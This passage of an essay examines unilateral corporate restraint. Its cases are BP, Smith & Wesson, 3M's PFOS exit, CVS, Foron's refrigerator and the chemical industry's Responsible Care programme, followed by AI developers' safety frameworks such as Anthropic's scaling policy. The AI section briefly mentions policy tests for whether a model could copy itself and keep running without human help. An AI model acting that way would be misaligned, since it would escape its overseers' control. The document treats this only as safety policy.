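Other oil companies could accept the science, leave a lobby and repair leaks without losing customers. Producing less oil would have cut their sales, because they had nothing comparable to sell in its place, whereas DuPont had been able to plan on selling substitutes for CFCs. Browne estimated in 1997 that solar power cost about twice as much as conventional electricity even at times of peak demand. It could not run most cars or any airliner, and skill at finding oil gave a company no special advantage in making solar panels.

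Browne also doubted that restraint by the big Western companies would help the climate. If they all shut down, he told Murray, it "wouldn't make a huge difference", because the OPEC countries would produce the oil. That is an extreme claim. If BP and its products caused 1% of human emissions, as Browne said in 1997, and BP cut output by 40% while rivals replaced half of the loss, the total would fall by

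0.01 × 0.40 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.002,

or 0.2%. With complete replacement the benefit would be zero, but that is unlikely for the reason the American court gave in the Wyoming coal case: the price would rise. Even so, BP's shareholders would bear a large loss for a small gain to the climate, and its competitors would collect the higher price.

### Leadership or greenwashing

People who worked with Browne disagree about his motives. Tom Burke, an environmentalist Browne hired as an adviser, told DeSmog that the change was "a genuine attempt" to turn BP into a modern energy company. Richard Ritchie, a political adviser at BP, thought Browne wanted people to see BP as the greenest oil company, and pointed out that he never moved most of BP's money out of oil and gas. Sir Peter Walters, a former head of BP, suggested that Browne was telling Tony Blair's new government what it wanted to hear. Walters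 rejected mainstream climate science, which gave him reason to doubt anyone's sincerity about it.

The 1997 speech is a weak example of greenwashing, because Browne gave the figure for emissions from BP's products and said plainly that the company expected to profit from growing demand for oil. His promises were modest, and BP kept the main one. The slogan "Beyond Petroleum" is a better example, because a driver who saw it at a filling station would not have learned that BP planned to sell more oil every year.

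The 2020 plan seems to have been a real commercial bet and more than publicity, since BP has written off more than $9 billion, largely on the businesses meant to replace its oil. BP's managers seem to have made the bet too early or carried it out badly, then lost patience when oil became more profitable. Nothing in the plan required the next chief executive to keep it.

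## Moves that failed to spread, and the bias in the famous cases

Most histories of corporate restraint start from an existing standard, such as the three-point belt, and work back to the firm that went first, so they rarely include firms whose rivals ignored them. The American gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed to new safety rules in 2000 and lost many of its customers, and no other gun maker followed. The pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, but its main competitors kept selling them. Two other cases had mixed results. 3M stopped making a persistent chemical in 2000, but other producers kept making it or a close relative for years. The German firm Foron went bankrupt after launching a cleaner refrigerator in 1993, but that type of refrigerator became normal across Europe.

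### Smith & Wesson's agreement on gun safety

On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the federal government, two states, and eleven cities and counties. HUD (2000), an announcement by the federal housing department, lists terms that covered how the company's guns were sold as well as how they were made. The company would put locks on its guns and spend 2% of revenue on "smart guns", which only an authorised person can fire. Dealers in its guns could sell at gun shows only if every seller there checked buyers' backgrounds. A customer buying several guns could take only one home and had to wait two weeks for the rest. A five-member commission, with one seat for the company, would oversee the agreement.

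No law or court had ordered any of it, but the company was also trying to escape litigation. It faced more than 30 lawsuits, mostly from cities, and the housing department was threatening another on behalf of some 3,200 public housing authorities. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history critical of the gun industry, draws on the memoir of Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary. Cuomo recalled that his staff telephoned five gun makers and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, responded.

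The White House (2000) hoped that "other responsible members of the gun industry" would step forward. Glock, which had briefly joined the secret talks, seemed the most likely to do so. It had contracts to supply about 60% of the country's 15,000 law-enforcement agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), and the government had promised to ask those agencies to give Smith & Wesson special consideration. But nearly all of the 100 or so people who called Glock about the deal opposed it. Four days after the signing, Glock refused to join, and its general counsel called the oversight commission "an absurd concept", according to News On 6's *Glock refuses to sign voluntary gun-control deal* (2000). Beretta also stayed out, according to NRA-ILA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000). Steering police orders to Smith & Wesson would have taken sales from its rivals, and Sturm, Ruger,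 the industry's trade association and seven makers of police guns asked a federal court to stop officials from doing it, according to Hausman.

Gun owners were even angrier. The National Rifle Association (NRA) called the agreement a "sellout" and backed a boycott. It also claimed that the new rules would cover every gun in any shop that stocked Smith & Wesson. Hausman puts the number of such shops at about 22,000. In April the company published its own interpretation, which required dealers to apply the rules only to its products. The Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, pointed out in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) that the same document described most of the agreement as existing company practice. Even the company's narrower interpretation gave shops a reason to drop the brand. Unlike the tuna boats, which had needed the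 big canners, gun shops could switch to selling Glocks.

Smith & Wesson's sales fell steeply, though the figures differ. Its British owner, Tomkins, reported turnover of $112 million and an operating profit of $13 million for the year to April 2000, followed by an operating loss of $4 million over the next six months (The Auto Channel, 2001). Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002) gives sales of $76.5 million for the year to April 2002, about a third lower than two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) put sales in 2000 at only about $50 million. The boycott does not explain all of the fall. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were dropping across the country as crime fell, and that one of Georgia's biggest gun shops was down about 20%. Still, Smith & Wesson went from a healthy profit to a loss within months of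 the boycott, so the boycott probably cost it a good deal.

Shultz had already lost his job by May 2001, when Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson to a start-up that made gun locks. Tomkins had paid more than $100 million for the company in 1987 and sold it for $15 million, though the buyer also guaranteed $30 million that Smith & Wesson owed to Tomkins.

Smith & Wesson never got the legal relief it had bargained for. Nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed had lawsuits pending, and by mid-2002 none had dropped the company from its lawsuit on the agreement's terms. The new owners considered the agreement unenforceable, and the housing department told them informally that it would not try to enforce it. Meanwhile about 28 states had passed laws against such suits, and in 2005 Congress gave the whole industry broad protection, including the firms that had conceded nothing. Cuomo believed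 the other manufacturers had stopped negotiating because they expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and grant them immunity.

### 3M's withdrawal from PFOS

On 16 May 2000, two months after the gun agreement, 3M announced that it would stop making products based on perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), a chemical that resists grease and water and hardly breaks down in nature. The announcement surprised many in the industry because 3M had made these products for decades (Higgins, 2003). The best-known, the fabric protector Scotchgard, brought in $325 million a year (Minnesota Public Radio, 2005). 3M reported that it ended most production before the end of 2000 and planned to end the rest, for a few critical uses such as aircraft hydraulics, by the end of 2002.

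Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) describes how 3M presented the phase-out as the act of a conscientious company while insisting that its products were safe. 3M's account left out the pressure it was under. According to a timeline in EWG's *For 20-plus years, EPA has failed to regulate 'forever chemicals'*, the company told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS builds up in human blood, and the agency began auditing 3M's studies in 1999. Rich Purdy, a 3M scientist, resigned in February 2000, partly because he thought the company had not reported all its findings. EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line* reports that the "voluntary" phase-out followed negotiations with the EPA. No rule required the phase-out when 3M acted, but the company had good reason to expect one.

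3M also made a related chemical, PFOA, and sold it to DuPont for making Teflon. When 3M left the business, DuPont began making PFOA itself, in North Carolina, in 2002, and replaced nearly all of the supply it needed. 3M had shown that a company could do without Scotchgard's old formula, but that didn't help DuPont make Teflon without PFOA. Producers in China and elsewhere continued to make PFOS, and Chinese output grew in the following years. Because 3M had been by far the largest producer of PFOS, the others could replace only part of its output, so world production probably fell a great deal.

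American law then followed 3M in a limited way. From 2002 the EPA issued rules requiring companies to notify it before making or importing certain chemicals of this type, including some that 3M had dropped, according to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*. As with the baby bottles, the main effect was to stop newcomers from reviving an abandoned product. Action on PFOA took longer. The EPA fined DuPont $10.25 million in 2005 for failing to report evidence of risk, and in 2006 eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, agreed with the agency to phase it out, according to Star Tribune's *Full disclosure*. A 2020 rule extended the restrictions to some imported goods, which in the EPA's view made competition fairer for the firms that had already quit. The Stockholm Convention, the international treaty on such pollutants, restricted PFOS only in 2009, with many exemptions,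 and listed PFOA in 2019.

Given what the EPA knew by 1999, the United States would probably have limited PFOS within several years even without 3M's decision. 3M's early exit kept a large quantity of the chemical out of the environment in the meantime, even though DuPont did not follow.

### CVS and cigarettes

CVS said in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and that September it removed tobacco products from its more than 7,800 stores. They had brought in about $2 billion a year, according to Fortune (2015). The company could afford the loss. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported that CVS's earnings rose anyway because of its business managing drug benefits for health plans. CVS was also trying to recast itself as a health-care provider, which selling cigarettes did not help.

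After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, kept selling them. Nothing forced them to follow CVS, since smokers had no reason to avoid a shop for stocking cigarettes and few other customers seem to have left over it. They could also gain the smokers CVS turned away.

*Impact of CVS pharmacy's discontinuance of tobacco sales on cigarette purchasing (2012-2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) used household purchase records to test CVS's claim that its decision had reduced smoking. It compared people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS with people who had bought them only elsewhere. The CVS customers were 38% more likely to stop buying for at least six months, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Consumers buy fewer cigarettes after CVS stops selling them*. This figure is relative, so if 10% of the other smokers stopped, about 14% of the CVS customers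 did. AJMC's *CVS Decision to Stop Tobacco Sales Reduced Cigarette Purchase* (2017) instead reported a 38% drop in purchases, which would be a far larger effect.

The estimate for the whole population is harder to accept. HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives* reports that cigarette sales fell by 1%, or 95 million packs, in 13 states over eight months. If 95 million packs were 1% of sales, those states would have bought 9.5 billion packs in eight months, more than the entire country did. The 95 million also looks too high compared with CVS's own sales. At $6 a pack, its $2 billion a year in tobacco sales comes to about 220 million packs in eight months, across all states. Smokers would have had to not replace at least 43% of those packs, although they could buy cigarettes at almost any gas station.

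CVS commissioned the study, and the company's chief medical officer co-wrote it. But Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher who was not involved, called the results "very strong evidence" that the decision reduced smoking. Some customers plausibly quit when a familiar shop stopped selling cigarettes. The effect was probably real but much smaller than the company's figure.

San Francisco banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2008, before CVS stopped selling tobacco. Massachusetts banned them statewide from the end of 2018, and New York State followed in 2020, but there is still no federal ban. CVS's example may have made the state laws easier to pass, since the largest objector had already left the debate, but local bans would have continued to spread without it.

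### Foron's refrigerator

Foron's rivals, by contrast, copied it almost at once. Foron was a nearly bankrupt East German firm that Greenpeace began to support in 1992. Its refrigerator was cooled by a mixture of propane and isobutane instead of CFCs or HFCs. The insulation was polystyrene, a legacy of East German shortages, according to Wölfel, who has studied the firm's history.

The established German makers campaigned against the design, claiming that it did not work, wasted energy and was dangerous, according to a chronology by Greenpeace. Greenpeace then advertised the refrigerator and collected 65,000 advance orders in four weeks. The big makers gave in, and in February 1993 Bosch, Siemens, Liebherr and Miele showed their own hydrocarbon versions at the industry's largest trade fair. Foron's first production models left the factory about a month later, on 15 March, according to Lohbeck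 (2004).

Foron sold 100,000 refrigerators between March and September of that year, according to India Environment Portal's *The Greenfreeze revolution*. But it could not keep the idea to itself, because manufacturers had used similar refrigerants some 40 years earlier, before CFCs displaced them, and there was little to patent. Other refrigerator makers and their suppliers did own patents on some of the rival chemicals, as The Open University's *Working with our environment* notes. Once Bosch and Siemens sold a similar product through their own dealers, Foron, a small firm, had little to offer except having been first. Foron went bankrupt in 1996, and the last of the successor companies that Wölfel lists ended in October 2001.

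The design outlasted the company. Electrolux adopted it, and by 1999 makers of cheap refrigerators such as Candy in Italy had too, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide*. In October 1993 German officials persuaded a World Bank committee to fund hydrocarbon as well as HFC projects in its programme for replacing CFCs, according to GIZ. Kelon, a large Chinese manufacturer, adopted the technology in 1994, and Whirlpool announced a switch in Argentina in 1997. The European Union banned HFCs with a strong warming effect from new household refrigerators only in 2015, when hardly any European maker still used them.

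Foron's move was barely restraint, because the firm gave up no profitable product and had little else to sell. The large makers had more to lose, and they changed because Greenpeace had shown them that 65,000 customers were waiting. Otherwise they would most likely have converted to HFC-134a, as they had planned. Greenpeace also needed Foron, because no West German factory was volunteering to build the refrigerator.

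### What a list of successes can't show

A calculation shows how far survivorship bias can mislead. Suppose that over several decades firms make 200 pledges to restrain themselves, half of them from dominant firms and half from small ones. These figures are invented:

| | Pledges | Became standards | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant firms | 100 | 10 | 10% | 83% |
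| Small firms | 100 | 2 | 2% | 17% |

Dominant firms were behind ten of the twelve standards, but 90% of market leaders' pledges failed. A historian who studies only the twelve standards may therefore overestimate how often a leader's pledge works. A firm deciding whether to act needs the success rate across all such pledges, including the failures.

The twelve successes do not even show that size helps. Change the example so that dominant firms make 180 of the pledges and small firms make 20, with the same ten and two successes. Dominant firms still account for 83% of the standards, but their success rate is now 5.6%, against 10% for the small firms. The general relation is

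success rate of dominant firms = (their share of successes × overall success rate) ÷ their share of pledges.

The result is 0.83 × 0.06 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 in the first example and 0.83 × 0.06 ÷ 0.90 = 0.056 in the second. A list of famous standards gives only the 0.83. The other two numbers in each calculation also depend on the forgotten pledges.

Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) describes a related problem. Managers copy the successful companies around them but can't see the ones that failed and closed. This makes risky practices in particular look better than they are. Suppose a bold move earns a 20% return for a quarter of the firms that try it and loses 10% for the rest, which then close, while cautious firms all earn 3%. A later observer sees bold firms earning 20% and cautious ones earning 3%, but the true average return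 for the bold move is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5%. Giving up a product before competitors do is risky in this sense, and Smith & Wesson survived only because somebody bought it cheaply.

To build a sound sample, researchers would choose some industries and a period, collect every pledge that newspapers, trade journals and company announcements recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and follow each one forward. They would need to decide in advance how costly a pledge must be to count, how many rivals must follow, and after how many years to check. Otherwise, someone could call 3M a success based on PFOS or a failure based on PFOA. It would also help to have people who do not know the outcome judge how costly each pledge was, because a move that everyone later copied tends to look easy in hindsight. To estimate what would have happened anyway, the researchers would compare each market with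 similar ones where no firm made a pledge.

Even then, the estimate would be rough. With 100 pledges in each group and success rates of 10% and 2%, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Splitting the sample further, by industry or by type of pledge, would soon leave too few successes to compare. The count would also miss some failures, because firms that consider restraint and decide against it, as Glock did, usually do so in private.

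Nobody seems to have built such a sample for unilateral restraint across industries, so there is no reliable figure for how often one firm's move becomes a standard. Studying the well-known cases more carefully cannot produce one.

### Companies that write their own history

The famous cases are also biased because much of the evidence comes from the firms themselves. Volvo and SC Johnson are the main sources for accounts of their own generosity and courage. 3M's announcement was true but misleading. The chemicals did persist in people's blood and the company did decide to stop making them, but a reader would not have guessed that the EPA was already involved. Outsiders know more today partly because the EPA and people suing the industry obtained internal documents. In 2001, the lawyer Rob Bilott gave the agency secret DuPont papers on PFOA.

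Governments and campaigners embellish too. The housing department called the Smith & Wesson deal a "breakthrough" less than a month before the company said the deal mostly described existing practice. Greenpeace gave 65,000 advance orders for its refrigerator in an early chronology, but 70,000 when it celebrated the refrigerator's 25th anniversary. The difference is small, but such figures rarely fall when a story is retold.

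The two biases reinforce each other, because companies don't commemorate failed pledges and often no company is left that wants to claim them. Foron no longer exists. Smith & Wesson's new owners had good reason to disown the agreement, and in 2002 they warned investors that being held to it could hurt handgun sales because no competitor had to follow similar terms. The surviving records of failed pledges are mostly annual reports, court files and publications by people who opposed them. The NRA's lobbying arm, for example, published Beretta's reasons for refusing to sign, which should be read as cautiously as Volvo's press releases.

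## What statistical studies and experiments found about self-regulation

Nobody has collected a fair sample of corporate pledges across industries, but researchers have tested two parts of the problem in detail. Several studies cover the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which spread to more than 100 companies with almost no enforcement. Its members cut pollution no faster than comparable non-members, and perhaps more slowly, although they may have had fewer accidents. Survey experiments have tested whether voluntary action by companies changes people's support for a law. One set found that voluntary action lowers support, and another found that it can raise support, possibly because the laws differed.

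### The Responsible Care programme

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The same association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, asked the FDA to act on baby bottles.

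King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no level of performance. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it.

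The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote, a decade after the programme began. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited how far the members could punish each other.

### Why poor performers had reason to join

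Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three weaknesses of self-regulation programmes. Firms with bad records may join to hide them (adverse selection). Members may stop trying because nobody can see what they do (moral hazard). Other firms may stay out and benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

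Dirty companies had the most to gain from Responsible Care. They were more likely to face campaigners, lawsuits and inspections, and after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. They could also learn more from the other members, because they had not yet made the basic improvements. Some may have joined to learn, so the presence of dirty companies does not by itself show bad faith.

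King and Lenox studied which firms joined the programme by comparing members with the rest of the industry. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

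Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that concentrated on chemicals. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, and so were companies in the dirtier branches of the industry.

### Whether members polluted less

A fair comparison of plants' emissions has to allow for what each plant makes and how big it is. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

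Members improved their scores slightly more slowly than non-members. Total emissions tell a similar story. After Responsible Care began, the average yearly improvement among non-members rose by about 11 percentage points compared with 1987–89. For members the gain was

0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017,

or about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped outsiders more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though the programme had probably contributed little to it.

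King and Lenox found no significant effect in either direction, however, when they compared each firm only with itself over time. This method removes any fixed difference between members and outsiders, such as more honest reporting, but it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme did not help its members is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

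As with forest certification, firms choose whether to join, and this can distort the comparison. If companies that find pollution hard to cut are the ones that join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

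Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and it becomes more likely to join. Membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If membership itself reduces pollution, emissions in Louisiana should fall. For firms with a single plant, the researchers used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

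They found that plants owned by members released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset more than three years of reductions. A plausible reason is that membership reduced the pressure from inspectors and campaigners without replacing it.

The size of that figure is doubtful. An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no difference on average, and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution in only a few versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that events at a company's plants in New Jersey affect its plants in Louisiana only through its membership in the programme. The programme would look better than it was if Dow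 applied what it had learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which could produce an apparent increase like the one they found.

Neither team could measure output directly, so both used the number of employees as a substitute. The federal database asks plants how their production has changed, but the answers are unreliable. For example, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a plant whose output falls by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Even so, the two teams used different methods and neither found that members reduced pollution faster. It would be surprising if both had missed a large benefit.

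### Accidents, audits and expulsion

The same researchers found a benefit for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again tried to correct for firms' choice to join. They estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which pairs each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

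The smaller figure is easier to believe. The larger estimate comes with another, of 5.75 fewer accidents per 100 plants, that covers only accidents related to process safety or to breaches of the codes. Those accidents could fall by more than the total only if other kinds became more common, or if the two figures have different bases. The larger estimate for all accidents implies that members would otherwise have had about 4.3 per 100 plants, so 0.66 is a reduction of roughly 15%. The researchers calculate that even this would save $180 million a year.

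A weak code would plausibly reduce accidents more than pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people. A manager who learns a safer procedure at an association meeting therefore has good reason to use it. A voluntary code can spread knowledge that firms already benefit from using, but it is less effective at getting them to do things that cost them money.

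The association tightened the programme under criticism. When King and Lenox's work drew attention in 2002, an industry representative said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). By 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification of its management system.

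*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* tests whether certification reduced accidents, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. It compares how accidents changed after 2005 at members' facilities and at similar facilities outside the programme, which had no new duty. The average effect was statistically insignificant, so chance could explain it.

That is weak evidence that the audits were useless, because accidents are rare. If members owned a third of the facilities and had 4.3 accidents per 100 facilities each year, they would have had about 21 accidents a year. A 15% improvement would prevent about three of them, while chance would often change the total by four or five. Six years of data help, but a modest benefit could still go unnoticed. The study also leaves out pollution, where the original programme had done worse.

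King became more optimistic. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he reports later research in which firms in the programme were more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. He credits changes to the programme. But firms that adopt such systems may be better run in other ways, so this evidence is less convincing than a before-and-after comparison with firms outside the programme.

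These studies cannot show what expulsion would have achieved, because the association expelled no members in the years King and Lenox examined. They instead cite the American nuclear industry, whose safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members' plants. The institute has twice passed its own assessment to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so its success may not be due to the threat of punishment alone. Still, the institute's members knew that a private warning could lead to a government order, while chemical companies faced no comparable threat from Responsible Care.

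### Whether a pledge makes people want a law less

According to the pre-emption model, firms can clean up just enough that campaigning for a law no longer seems worth the effort. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with survey experiments on three groups that can demand environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach activists. The researchers told respondents about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this affected support for government regulation.

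Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The results for activists and officials probably matter most in practice, because the people who campaign for bills and draft them usually know about a trade association's code, and few voters do.

In an experiment, unlike in a historical case, researchers can choose at random who reads about the voluntary programme. If 60% of people who read nothing about it want a strict law, compared with 50% of those who read that the whole industry has joined, the information must have caused the 10-point difference, give or take sampling error.

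A survey can't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it would survive a campaign arguing that the pledge is inadequate, like the one the tuna canners soon faced. Respondents also had no reason to doubt that firms would do what the survey described, but the record of Responsible Care suggests that such doubt is often justified.

Another pair of studies reached a different conclusion. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, published soon afterwards, reports that companies can increase public support for legislation by announcing changes to their practices, although the effect depends on a person's political views. One explanation is that a company's action persuades people that the problem is real and needs a rule.

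The two findings may be compatible because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues studied support for rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the other studies concerned laws that would require the practice companies had already adopted. Someone who learns that most shops have stopped selling a product may well think it reasonable to ban it everywhere, but lose interest in a more ambitious law. If so, voluntary action makes it easier to pass a law but tends to fix that law at the level firms have already chosen, as happened with baby bottles. This is a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the strictness of the law while keeping the pledge the same.

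None of these experiments includes a law's opponents. A first mover can weaken their case, as Arco and DuPont did, so it can lower public demand for a law and still make the law more likely to pass, if it reduces the industry's resistance by more. Only a comparison of actual bills, including ones that failed, could measure the net effect.

A single firm that restrains itself first probably runs little risk of pre-empting a law, but the risk grows as rivals follow. The best-known chemical companies, at least, had joined Responsible Care while its standards were still vague and nobody audited them. King reports that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. It is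 unclear whether that effort succeeded, since chemical plants still had to meet strict federal rules on hazardous air pollution during the 1990s.

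## AI safety frameworks: from one company's policy to law, 2019–2026

Responsible Care let each chemical company grade itself against codes that set no level of performance. AI developers' safety frameworks started in much the same way, but legislators took them up far sooner. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring large developers to write, publish and follow one. The boldest part of Anthropic's policy, a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, spread less widely, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

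### Two models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial product, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model that November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so others could soon reproduce what it withheld.

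In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it, partly to test it further and partly to avoid speeding up a race between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to launch its own chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, and Anthropic may have lost the lead in a very large market as a result.

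### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Both decisions concerned a single model. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic instead set out in advance when it would hold back future models. The first version, Anthropic (2023), sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it could give some information about weapons but too unreliably to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on tests of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

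The policy then worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tests a model for the next level's dangerous capabilities whenever its "effective compute" has grown fourfold, and every three months after that. Effective compute is the computing power the training would have taken without any improvement in methods.
2. The tests are deliberately too sensitive. They should trigger while the model is still about six times short, in effective compute, of the truly dangerous level.
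3. If a test triggers and the next level's safeguards are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic pauses training. It may resume if it finds that the test was too cautious. Otherwise it has to wait until the safeguards against theft are in place.

Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute is frequent enough for a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 100, so that the tests trigger from about 17. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 16, just below the trigger, and next tests it at 64, when the tests trigger before it reaches 100. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the same model could reach 128 before the next test.

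For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. It would release such a model only after expert testers had spent dozens of hours on each subject without getting seriously dangerous help from it. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote that matters for what came later, Anthropic measured risk as if no other advanced AI systems existed, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe.

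The policy was early, but at first it required little of Anthropic, since it changed none of the products the company was selling. Anthropic began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it later called reasonable cost. It did not follow every detail of the policy. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) lists tests completed three days late, tests that left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set not designed around the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had endangered anyone. In October 2024 the second version lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could measure such margins reliably.

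### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the three texts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three name the threats they cover, such as help with biological weapons. The 2025 edition adds that all three provide for tests during training, before release and afterwards, and that the companies express an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

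The first versions differed more in how often they required tests and in what happened when safeguards were late:

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | ASL-1 to ASL-4 and above | Low, medium, high, critical | "Critical capability levels" in each field |
| Tests after compute grows | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times (an aim) |
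| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training and delay release | No release above medium, no further development above high | Put release or development on hold, or take other protective steps |

The last row shows that the promise became less strict as it spread. Google DeepMind could meet its own terms by adding more precise tests, without stopping anything.

In the same month, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.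 IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework as they had agreed to, including most of the best-known American developers. Publishing a framework can therefore be called an industry standard, at least in the United States. It is harder to say whether following one is also standard, because until 2025 nobody outside a company had the power to check.

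### What the laws require

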